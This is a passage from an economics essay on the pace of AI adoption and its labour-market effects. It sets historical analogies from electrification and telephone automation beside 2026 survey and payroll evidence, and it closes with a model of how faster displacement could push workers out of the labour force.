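AT&T's monopoly makes the comparison harder. Thousands of independent telephone companies had entered the industry after Bell's patents expired in 1894, and some used Strowger's system long before AT&T did. But AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect its network to others, so the independents could not easily take its customers. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that competition would have sped up automation, because each competitor would have had fewer customers to spread the cost over. They point out that state-run services in Britain and Australia were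 also slow. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to replace its manual exchanges with automatic ones, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. None of these cases shows how quickly an industry changes when a new firm can compete freely for customers.

The transition took sixty years nationally, but individual operators could have only a few months to adjust. Most smaller cities switched to dial all at once, and the number of operators there fell by nearly half. In a separate study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who entered the labour market after the switch got other jobs, many of them in offices and services. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working ten years later.

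### Single tasks and whole systems

Some technologies spread fast because people can use them without changing much else. Farmers could plant hybrid corn and doctors could prescribe antibiotics without reorganising how they worked. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make a similar distinction for AI in their book *Power and Prediction* (2022), which Feigenbaum and Gross draw on. A "point solution" fits into an existing process, as fraud detection does at a bank. A "system solution" produces gains only after a firm designs a new process around it.

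Their example of a system solution is a shop that sends people goods before they order them. Slightly better predictions of what customers want help an online shop recommend products without changing anything else. If the predictions became good enough, the shop could ship goods first and let customers return what they did not want. It would then need a cheap way to collect returns, different warehouses and probably different contracts with suppliers. The value of better prediction could therefore rise slowly for years, then jump once predictions were good enough to make the new system profitable.

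When the US Internal Revenue Service replaced the manual processing of tax returns with computers in the 1960s, it had to introduce taxpayer identification numbers, move work from branches to central offices and review the organisation of the whole agency. David argues that when companies later adopted personal computers, they tended to start with whatever required the least reorganisation, so staff produced better-looking documents and more reports while the structure of their work hardly changed. A claims handler who uses a chatbot to polish her letters is similarly improving her documents while the structure of her work stays much the same.

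This pattern affects productivity statistics. Suppose an insurer has 100 staff who produce 100 units of output a year. For three years, ten of them stop handling claims to redesign the claims desk, so output falls to 90. In the fourth year they go back to claims, and the redesigned desk produces 115. Statisticians would count a new building as investment, but they mostly do not count new procedures, so measured productivity first falls by 10 per cent. It then jumps, and part of the jump is a return on the 30 person-years of work that went into the redesign.

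Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph. It is a reason not to dismiss AI over weak productivity figures. But productivity also dips at first when staff spend three years on a redesign that fails, so the dip is not evidence that a boom will follow. David also warned of "blind alleys", new ways of working that firms try at some cost and later abandon.

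Steady employment is also poor evidence that workers' jobs are safe, because firms preparing to automate may need more people for a time. In the months before AT&T automated a telephone exchange, it needed temporary operators for jobs that would disappear on the day of the change.

### Why the remaining tasks limit the gain

Tasks are complements if each is more useful when there is more of the others. The weak-link argument is that if tasks are complements, the ones AI cannot do will limit the economy's total output, however good AI becomes at the rest.

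Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Fifty do office tasks that AI can take over, and fifty do tasks it cannot, such as nursing and plumbing. Economists measure how easily one kind of work can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is 0.5, replacement is possible but difficult, and output is

*Y* = 2 / (1/*A* + 1/*B*).

*A* is the amount of office work and *B* the amount of other work, each as a multiple of its starting level, so *A*, *B* and output all start at 1. If AI makes office work practically unlimited and free, 1/*A* falls to zero and output becomes 2*B*. If the fifty office workers do not find other work, *B* stays at 1 and output doubles. If they all move to the other work and do it as well as the people already there, *B* doubles and output quadruples.

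A tenfold increase in office work would raise output to 1.82 even if nobody moved. Beyond that point, better AI for the same tasks adds almost nothing. Output can grow much further only if people move or AI learns to do more kinds of task, as the next table shows.

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if freed workers stay put | Output if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 |
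| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

If a share *s* of tasks becomes free, output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) when workers stay put and to 1/(1 − *s*)² when they move. Raising the share from 90 to 99 per cent therefore adds more output than the first 90 per cent did. This helps explain why people who disagree only about whether AI will manage the last tenth of human work can make very different forecasts of growth.

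Growth also depends on how quickly workers move to other tasks. If 5 per cent of the freed office workers moved into the remaining tasks each year, output in the first example would take twenty years to rise from 2 to 4, even if AI had taken over all office work on the first day. That is growth of about 3.5 per cent a year after the initial jump.

Reallocation matters even more for incomes. When office tasks cost nothing, all the income in this example goes to people who do the other tasks. If nobody moves, fifty people share an output of 2, so each earns four times as much as before, and the fifty former office workers earn nothing. If all the office workers move, a hundred people share an output of 4, and each earns four times as much as before. All the extra output goes to those who moved, and the nurses and plumbers earn the same in both cases.

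These results depend on the strong assumptions that wages follow what workers add to output, that AI's owners charge nothing for it, and that people want to buy four times as much. If the elasticity were above 1, the remaining tasks would set no ceiling, because people could replace nursing and plumbing with enough of what AI provides. New tasks that suit people better could also appear. Still, the example shows why slow retraining can coexist with a booming economy, and why the boom alone would do little for workers waiting to retrain.

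### Which of the old delays AI shares

Much of the delay in factories and telephone exchanges came from owners having to buy motors or switching equipment, and sometimes new buildings, while the old ones still worked. Most office staff already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI. Developers need more data centres and electricity, but a firm such as an insurer can adopt AI without replacing its building. For work that needs robots, however, firms must buy expensive machines and fit them into existing sites. AI could help design those machines faster, but the factories that make them would still take time to build.

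Learning how to use the new technology was the other large cause of delay. Manufacturers took until about the turn of the century to see that the main benefit of electric motors was a better factory layout. AI could shorten this learning. For example, an insurer could have AI study its old claims, propose new procedures and write the software to try them. Once a design works, a software company can copy it for other insurers, whereas AT&T still had to rewire each telephone exchange by hand even after it had a repeatable plan for converting them.

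Some lessons, however, come only from use. Until customers tried dialling for themselves, AT&T could not know how many would resent it. An insurer likewise has to wait months or years to find out whether its new procedures lead to more lawsuits or attract more dishonest claims, even if AI can analyse the results faster once they arrive.

How AI affects agreement between parties depends on why they have not agreed. Sometimes the obstacle is technical. When shops began using barcode scanners in the 1970s, the scanners were of little use until suppliers printed codes on their packages. AI can sometimes remove the need for such a standard. If a model can read a builder's estimate in any format, neither of the two imaginary insurers has to persuade the builders to buy new software. The letters on the telephone dial similarly let old exchange names work with new machines.

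A conflict of interest is harder to remove. If an insurer and its software supplier each want the other to pay for wrongly refused claims, they will still disagree even if a model can draft the contract in minutes. AT&T needed regulators' consent for new prices, and its executives had to face union representatives at congressional hearings about the lost jobs. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg hypothesize that institutions change more slowly than leading technologies, so an economy can be stuck with institutions that suited the previous technology.

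Faster learning may therefore shorten the whole process less than it seems. Suppose an insurer needs two years to put systems in place, three to learn how to use them and four to reach agreement with regulators, suppliers and staff. If AI cut the first two periods by 80 per cent but didn't shorten the negotiations, the total would fall from nine years to five. If all three ran at the same time, the process would take four years with or without AI. The comparison with electricity is weak for lightly regulated office work that one firm can reorganise alone, but much stronger where several parties with different interests have to consent.

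### Whether the lags have become shorter

People try new products sooner than they used to. Netflix took two and a half years to reach a million users, Instagram two and a half months and ChatGPT five days, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*. But these figures measure how quickly people sign up, which they can do without changing how they work. Similarly, a factory owner in 1890 could have tried a small motor without changing how the factory worked.

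David offers a better comparison. Electricity's share of the power that drove machinery in American factories took 25 years to rise from about 0.5 to 38 per cent. Computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment made the same rise in about 18 years, from 1979 to 1997. On these figures, the lag was more than a quarter shorter for computers.

David did not accept that conclusion. The computer figures count improvements in quality, so faster machines raise the computer share even if a firm owns no more of them, while the electricity figures count only horsepower. The figure for 1997 is also an extrapolation from the early 1990s. He therefore looked instead at the motors that drove tools and machines directly, which mattered most for productivity. Their share of factory power grew by 26.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, almost as fast as the computer share,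 which grew by 26.4 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997.

This comparison covers only two technologies in one country, and the two measures still differ. It gives little support to the idea that each new technology automatically spreads faster than the last. But AI might spread faster, because it could help its users reorganise, which neither motors nor computers could do.

The Nobel laureate economist Philippe Aghion expects AI to add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, compared with 0.8 for information technology and 1.3 for electricity, according to INSEAD Knowledge. That would leave productivity about 7 per cent higher after ten years, far below the doubling in the weak-link example. But he extrapolated from those earlier technologies, which assumes that AI will resemble them.

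## How far AI has spread through firms and jobs by late 2026

Recent data offer more direct evidence than history of how fast AI will spread, but they seem to conflict. In late 2026 about a quarter of American employers told the Census Bureau that they used AI, while spending records suggested that more than half paid for it. Accurate figures can support the view that AI is spreading slowly or the view that it is spreading fast, because they measure different things. Some count the people who use AI, and others count the firms that use it at all. Few measure how much working time involves AI, and hardly any measure how much work firms have handed over to it entirely.

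### People and firms that use AI

About 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, according to the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used four rounds of the same survey, the last in May 2026, to look at individual tasks. Workers saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and said which ones they regularly did and which of those generative AI had helped with. People used it in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks fewer than half of the workers did, so even people who do almost the same work differ a lot in whether they use AI.

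The main count of firms using AI comes from the Census Bureau, which sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. It asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces how the wording has changed. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. The broader question raised the share of firms that said yes from about 10 to about 18 per cent, so a chart that joins the two series shows a jump caused by the new wording. A presidential order requires federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", so since 19 October 2026 the survey has used that term and explained that it is the new name for AI. The share was 24.6 per cent just before this second change and 24.2 per cent just after, so the new term seems to have had little effect.

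The consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that, since the survey question became broader, the share of employers using AI has risen from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 per cent in the two weeks to 1 November 2026. If it kept rising by the same number of points each year, half of employers would use AI around the end of 2029. Firms have also adopted AI faster than they expected. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 per cent of businesses surveyed from December to early May expected to be using it within six months. By November the actual share was above that range.

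Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In Willison's averages for the six surveys up to early October, 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of firms with fewer than 50. This matters for jobs because a large firm's decision affects more people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the start of 2026, or 32 per cent when firms were weighted by employment.

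Allen also cites a survey of senior executives in which firms that had adopted AI employed 78 per cent of the labour force. Weighting explains only part of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent, because it adds just 14 points to the Census figure. The rest must come from who answers and what they are asked. For example, an executive might count a trial in one department that the person who fills in the Census form has never heard of.

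The estimate of more than half comes from an index described in the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp, a company that handles other firms' spending, builds the index by counting how many of those firms pay AI companies. Ramp's customers may not be typical, and the index misses free tools and AI features built into other software, so the estimate could be too high or too low. In September 2026, finance and insurance had the second-highest rate of any industry, after information, which includes software and publishing. The imaginary insurer in the earlier examples would probably be paying for AI already.

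### Working time and work handed over

The most recent figure for working time spent using AI covers only executives. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than two thirds regularly used AI, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. That is just under 4 per cent of a forty-hour week, slightly more than the 0.5 to 3.5 per cent that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for American working hours in August 2024. Executives are not typical workers, so the two figures do not show a trend.

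The hours people spend using AI are also becoming a poorer measure of how much work it does. A programmer who spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent, then leaves it to work all night, is counted as using AI for ten minutes. If firms begin to rely on such agents, those hours could stay flat or even fall while AI does far more of the work.

There seems to be no official count of work that firms have handed over entirely to AI. The nearest evidence is from extra questions the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports that two thirds of the firms using AI mainly used it to help people with their tasks. The other third may still have used people, for example to check everything AI produced.

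A single survey can often supply evidence for both sides.

| Source | Suggests fast diffusion | Suggests slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, level of use | 41% of large firms use AI | 75% of all employers do not |
| Census Bureau, growth in use | About 8 points in the latest year, up from about 4 | About 45% in the latest year, down from 68% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% of firms use AI | 90% of executives report no effect on their firm's jobs or productivity |

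The growth figures come from different versions of the question, so neither comparison is exact. Still, a share that rises from 6 to 10 per cent has grown faster in percentage terms than one that rises from 17 to 25, although fewer firms have adopted AI. Neither the growth rate nor the number of adopters measures how much work the new users give to AI.

### The Federal Reserve's assessment

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published on 12 November 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that AI adoption was growing rapidly, but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. They judged the effects on jobs to be small and somewhat mixed, with some sign of an effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. Productivity growth had risen in recent years, but mostly before generative AI spread, so they did not attribute much of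 the increase to AI.

AI's clearest effects came from data centre construction, which had raised some prices enough to add to overall inflation. Carollo and colleagues nevertheless expect large and lasting productivity gains, and think most of the labour market transition probably lies ahead.

Most of the paper's analysis was completed in June. From mid-June to the start of November, the share of employers using AI rose from 20.6 to 25.0 per cent, and several of the main employment studies appeared in August and September. The paper is therefore a good account of the first half of 2026, but it cannot be used to rule out a change in the second half.

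Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum* (2026) that enthusiasts had predicted AI would have a larger effect on productivity than electrification, but that so far the effect did not look quite that large.

Four days later, her bank hosted a conference at which economists and executives advised Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) summarised the economists' view of AI use as "wide but shallow". Nick Bloom of Stanford, a co-author of *Firm Data on AI*, was among the economists on the programme of the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026). That paper's findings fit the description well, since most firms use AI but their executives spend little time on it. Baslandze, Edwards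 and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI, Productivity, and Work* from a survey of American executives, who also believed that AI had raised productivity by more than was measured.

Large firms use AI almost twice as often as small ones, and Yotzov and colleagues found more use in younger and more productive firms. Because every firm can buy much the same models, these differences must come from the firms. They explain why some firms are ahead of others at a given time, but they do not show that firms alone set the pace, because better AI could still speed up adoption for all of them. If the next model halved the work of connecting AI to old records, large and small insurers might both adopt it sooner and the gap between them could remain.

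The economists also warned that white-collar workers might suffer a "China shock", a reference to the American factory jobs lost to Chinese imports, mainly in the 2000s. Those losses hit particular towns severely while the national economy kept growing. A similar shock from AI could be serious for the people affected and still barely show in national figures.

Executives at the conference described much larger effects. Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said twice as many new businesses were launching on its platform each week as a year earlier. Start-ups were also more willing than established companies to let AI develop products and fix faults on its own. These executives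 run technology companies, where AI is most useful and people adopt it most readily, so their experience is probably better evidence of what AI can do than of its typical effect. Collison's figure is the most relevant to the dispute, because new firms could spread AI without waiting for old ones to reorganise.

How far AI has spread through health care depends on which uses people count. In the latest Census survey, 25.3 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the average for all employers. Erik Wexler, who runs the hospital group Providence, said that AI transcription saved some of its doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. The investor Marc Andreessen told the conference that regulation could keep the industry from changing quickly. But AI can take over notes without a change in who may diagnose a patient, so a regulated industry can adopt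 AI early and still be slow to let it replace professional judgement.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most prominent evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from the payroll company ADP's records for millions of American workers. The August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records, up to June 2026, to compare occupations that are highly exposed to AI with less exposed ones. An occupation is highly exposed if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks.

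Researchers found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. For example, if each group had started with 100 workers and the less exposed group had grown to 110, the highly exposed group would have about 89. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

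Several features of the pattern are consistent with AI being the cause. The declines occurred mainly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists people. Young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well. Experienced workers gained in jobs that rely more on knowledge learned through practice. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, and base pay hardly changed.

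The economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, they say that the gap shrinks when they account for education and that part of it began before generative AI was in wide use. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Their November 2025 version found a 16 per cent decline after controlling for anything that affected a whole firm's hiring. With improved data, such estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on the details of the method. This weakens the result considerably, because these estimates are the best protection against mistaking a bad year at certain employers for an effect of AI.

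One problem with this approach is that employers may not use AI in the occupations exposed to it. Danish data avoid this problem. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses an official survey to identify which firms first used AI in 2023. It estimates each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then uses monthly wage records to measure how far the firm's employment later departed from that trend.

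By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI was about 11 per cent below trend, relative to similar firms that had not. The shortfall was about 25 per cent in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7 per cent in others. Adopters hired fewer people but did not lay off more, and wages were unaffected. The whole decline came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15 per cent below trend. Larger adopters moved staff out of exposed occupations but kept total employment on trend.

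The two studies agree despite covering different countries and using different methods, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone. But neither shows what would have happened without AI. A Danish firm that adopted it in 2023 may already have planned to grow with fewer staff, and two years of recovery from the pandemic are a short period on which to base a trend that runs to late 2025. Bonin and colleagues also found the effect too small to appear in national employment. Exposed industries did lose jobs, but firms that had adopted AI accounted for only about a quarter of that pattern. The rest arose because those industries had more shrinking firms of every kind.

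### Studies that find little or no effect

If employers are hiring fewer young people, new graduates should be among the first affected. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for signs of this in the government's monthly household survey. They chose June to August 2026 because unemployment among recent graduates is normally highest in summer, and because 2026 might be the first year firms used AI widely enough for an effect to show.

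In household survey data, unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. The survey includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a modest rise, but it should have detected a collapse in their job prospects.

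Firms report that AI has changed employment very little. When the Census Bureau asked how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 95.7 per cent of the answers were "no change", 2.3 per cent were an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that the answers were similar two years earlier and across firms of different sizes. They show the direction of each change but not how many jobs it involved. Bonney and colleagues, using the same supplementary questions, also link broader use of AI within a firm to employment decreases, so the overall figures may not reflect what happens at the firms that use AI most.

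Workers' accounts are similar. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three per cent of the sample is fewer than forty people, and they may not know why they lost their jobs. The survey also doesn't count jobs that employers never advertised.

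In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) found nearly the opposite of the Stanford study. They compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. They found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations. The largest decline, 24.3 per cent, was among service workers. But Bick and colleagues found that AI use was lowest in personal service jobs, which suggests that something other than AI held back at least some of those wages.

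### How the studies can disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how studies decide which jobs are exposed to AI. Bick and colleagues compared several common exposure scores with what workers said they used AI for. The scores accounted for between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical jobs have high scores but relatively low use, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. A study that treats claims clerks as highly affected may therefore be measuring people who have barely started to use AI.

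Records of chatbot conversations have a different weakness, which is that the software sorting them usually has no information about the user's occupation and so assigns them to generic tasks. It classified more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, a listed task in occupations that employ only 2.4 per cent of workers. A lawyer who asks for help with a contract can end up in the same category as a newspaper editor. Bick and colleagues conclude that exposure measures built from such records are probably inaccurate, and they name the Stanford study and Edlich and Slok's among the studies that use such measures. The problem is less serious for the Stanford study because its result holds with other measures of exposure.

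Even a perfect list of tasks wouldn't show how an employer combines them. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of about 35 did. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he contrasts it with the National Economic Council, also in the White House, where he thinks jobs are safer because staff spend much more of their time running meetings and building coalitions. The two councils hire similar young economists, so an occupational measure would probably give both groups the same score.

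Interest rates are another possible explanation. The Federal Reserve raised them sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared, and more expensive borrowing can lead employers to hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for how sensitive jobs are to higher rates or leave out technology firms. Higher rates therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the role of education is still unresolved. If demand for graduates weakened for some other reason, employment would fall more in exposed occupations because they employ more graduates.

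The studies also measure different outcomes, and a fall in hiring affects some of them long before others. Suppose a claims department has 100 staff. Each year ten older handlers leave and ten new ones start at the age of 22, so 40 are aged 22 to 25. The insurer then halves its hiring but lays nobody off, so a count of layoffs would not register the change. After two years the department has 30 young handlers, a fall of 25 per cent, and 90 staff in total, a fall of 10 per cent. If such departments employed a tenth of a country's workers and employment elsewhere stayed the same, total employment would fall by 1 per cent.

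Unemployment might not rise either. Fairlie and Wu would not count a graduate as unemployed if she could not become a claims handler but found work in a shop. The Stanford study would still show one fewer young person in an exposed occupation, so both results can be right. On present evidence, employers have probably cut entry-level hiring in some exposed jobs because of AI, but the size of the cut is uncertain and it has not led to a general loss of work.

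### How evenly AI is improving

Whether the effects stay small depends partly on how AI improves. It might suddenly master one group of tasks after another, or get gradually better at almost everything. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested these possibilities on ordinary work. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, keeping those in which text matters and a language model could save time. Forty-one models produced answers, which people with experience of the work rated from 1 to 9. A score of at least 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits.

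Across all models, 60 per cent of answers met that standard, and 27 per cent were better than an average worker's. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, about 50 per cent. Success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, from about 68 per cent on a ten-minute task to 55 per cent on one that takes nearly seventeen hours, according to the researchers' fitted curve. Newer models did better by a similar amount on short and long tasks, which is the "rising tide" of the title. In a "crashing wave", models would go quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding.

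The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, they will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues infer that governments still have time to build institutions that can respond, because broad improvement over several years is easier to foresee than a sudden leap.

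The inference is reasonable, but there may be less time than the projection suggests. Mertens and colleagues call it a fast scenario, but their data only cover models up to the third quarter of 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. If the failure rate on these tasks fell 1.9 times as fast from then on, it would drop from 30 to 5 per cent by about early 2029 instead of early 2032.

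Smooth improvement can also lead to abrupt adoption. An insurer might check every answer until 95 per cent of them need no edits, then stop checking. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task new models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. At that pace, ten-hour tasks would reach the insurer's threshold about nine months after one-hour tasks. Workers would have years of warning that AI was improving, but those who moved from short tasks to longer ones would gain less than a year. Firms that risk more serious mistakes would set a higher threshold, which would spread adoption over a longer period. An insurer would also learn little from the rating of a single answer about whether AI can work with its old records or who is liable when it fails.

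### Slow diffusion or a delay before rapid change

Small effects in 2026 are consistent with both a slow transition and the early part of a fast one. Suppose AI does 1.5 per cent of all work in 2026. If its share rose by 1.5 points a year, it would reach 3 per cent in 2027, 4.5 per cent in 2028 and 9 per cent in 2031. If its share doubled each year, it would reach 3 per cent in 2027, 6 per cent in 2028 and 48 per cent in 2031. Surveys as inconsistent as today's could easily miss the difference in 2028.

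Weak productivity growth cannot distinguish the two either, because firms may produce less at first while they redesign their work. Some other observations could distinguish them.

| What to watch | If diffusion is slow | If a rapid change is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that already use AI | They keep using it lightly as models improve | They give it much more work soon after each improvement |
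| Checking by people | Firms still review most of what AI produces | Many firms stop reviewing whole groups of tasks within a year or two |
| Large firms that adopted early | Employment stays on trend | Employment falls below trend, as at small Danish adopters |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | They keep pace with other workers | A gap opens for them too, and dismissals rise |
| New firms | They need about as many staff as earlier start-ups did | They win customers from older firms with far fewer staff |

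The most informative measure would be how much of AI's work firms still check, because it distinguishes AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. It is also what existing surveys measure worst. The Census Bureau could ask firms that use AI what share of its output nobody reviews, and repeat the question every few months. A rise in the number of firms using AI would be much less informative, since a firm counts as a user whether AI drafts its emails or settles its claims.

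Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over three years and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. If the executives are right, displacement will remain modest until at least 2029. But American firms have already adopted AI faster than they had predicted six months earlier. If the first year's results differ widely from the executives' forecast, that would be an early sign that they were wrong to expect slow change.

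## What a faster transition costs and what delay costs

If AI takes over the same work in five years instead of fifteen, and the economy ends up the same, the faster transition has the advantage that people enjoy the gains sooner. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, argues that it can still be worse, because an economy can retrain and place only so many displaced workers a year. When too many lose their jobs at once, some give up waiting and leave the labour force.

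### The same displacement in less time

Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, assumes that AI will eventually take over 35 per cent of all work. A tenth of that has already happened when his calculation begins, so AI has yet to displace 31.5 per cent of the workforce, whatever the speed. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest halfway up, and slowly again near the top. If *a* is the share of eventual adoption reached so far, and *κ* sets the speed, adoption rises at a yearly rate of

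*κa*(1 − *a*).

On this curve, the ratio *a*/(1 − *a*) grows at the constant rate *κ*. Going from 10 to 90 per cent adoption raises the ratio 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln(81)/*κ*, or about 4.39/*κ*, years. That is 14.6 years on the slower of his two main paths (*κ* = 0.3) and 4.4 years on the faster one (*κ* = 1).

Displacement peaks when *a* is one half, because *a*(1 − *a*) then reaches its maximum of one quarter. At that point, AI displaces workers at a rate of 0.35 × *κ*/4 of the workforce per year.

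| | Slower path | Faster path |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10 to 90 per cent adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Time from the start to the peak | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Peak displacement, share of workforce per year | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Total displacement still to come | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force | 8% | 26% |

### How the queue grows

The last row depends on adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers an economy can retrain and place in new work each year. This capacity requires instructors, training places, credentials and counselling, which governments and firms cannot expand quickly. In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, capacity is 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year, the same as peak displacement on the slower path.

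In a country with 100 million workers, AI displaces 28 million people as adoption goes from 10 to 90 per cent. On the slower path, the country could place up to 38 million people in new jobs in that time. On the faster path it could place at most 11.5 million, so at least 16.5 million would still be waiting or have given up.

Waits lengthen well before the system reaches capacity. With no queue, retraining and finding a job take about nine and a half months on average. If *U* is the number of people waiting and *Z* is capacity, the system places *Z*(1 − e^(−1.26*U*/*Z*)) people each year. The table applies this formula to the same country.

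| People waiting | Placed per year | Average wait at that queue length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 0.6 million | 11 months |
| 2.5 million | 1.8 million | 16 months |
| 5 million | 2.4 million | 25 months |
| 10 million | 2.6 million | 46 months |

A person in the queue sometimes gets a chance to leave the labour force, for example through disability insurance or early retirement. She takes it if leaving is worth more to her than staying. Staying is less attractive when the wait is longer or the new jobs pay less, and their pay falls when many people finish retraining at about the same time. In the example, 2.5 million people leave on the slower path and 8.2 million on the faster one.

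Unemployment statistics do not count people who have stopped looking for work, so the unemployment rate could fall even as people leave the labour force. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has also warned that job losses may come before new jobs and reduce participation in the labour force, according to investingLive's *AI could trigger most significant reorganization of work in generations*. She suggested the effect could be temporary, whereas Levy Yeyati fears that many people will not come back.

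The 8 per cent is an input to the model, taken from a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced American workers. About 4 per cent of those under 35 had left the labour force, compared with 18 per cent of those aged 55 to 67. The 26 per cent is a projection that depends on how strongly people react to worse prospects. Levy Yeyati takes that reaction from extensions of unemployment benefit between 2007 and 2011, when ten more weeks of benefit lowered the monthly chance that a long-term unemployed person would leave the labour force by about half a percentage point. He assumes that a quarter of this effect was lasting. Ten more weeks of benefit is very different from a queue of several years, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

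### How large the gains must be

Faster adoption also brings forward whatever AI adds to output, which gives the economy the equivalent of about six extra years of the full gain over the whole transition. The faster path is worthwhile only if AI raises output per worker by at least 12.0 per cent, or 7.2 per cent if the free time of people who leave the labour force is counted as well as market output. These are one-off increases over the whole transition, after subtracting the costs of the AI and the reorganisation.

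A rough calculation, ignoring the timing of gains and losses, shows where the 12 per cent comes from. Out of every 100 workers, 5.7 more leave the labour force on the faster path. Each gives up future earnings worth about 13.4 years of average pay, or 76 years' pay in total. Longer waits add about half as much again, bringing the total to roughly 112. The gain is 12 per cent more output for six years, which equals 72 per cent of one year's output. Because wages are 60 per cent of output in the model, that is worth 120 years' pay for every 100 workers, close to the 112 lost.

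The lower threshold is calculated with free time valued at 58 per cent of the earnings people give up, a figure from an experiment in which researchers offered job applicants different combinations of pay and hours. Someone who stops working because the queue is hopeless may value her free time less. If she values it at 30 per cent of the earnings she gives up, the threshold rises from 7.2 to 9.5 per cent.

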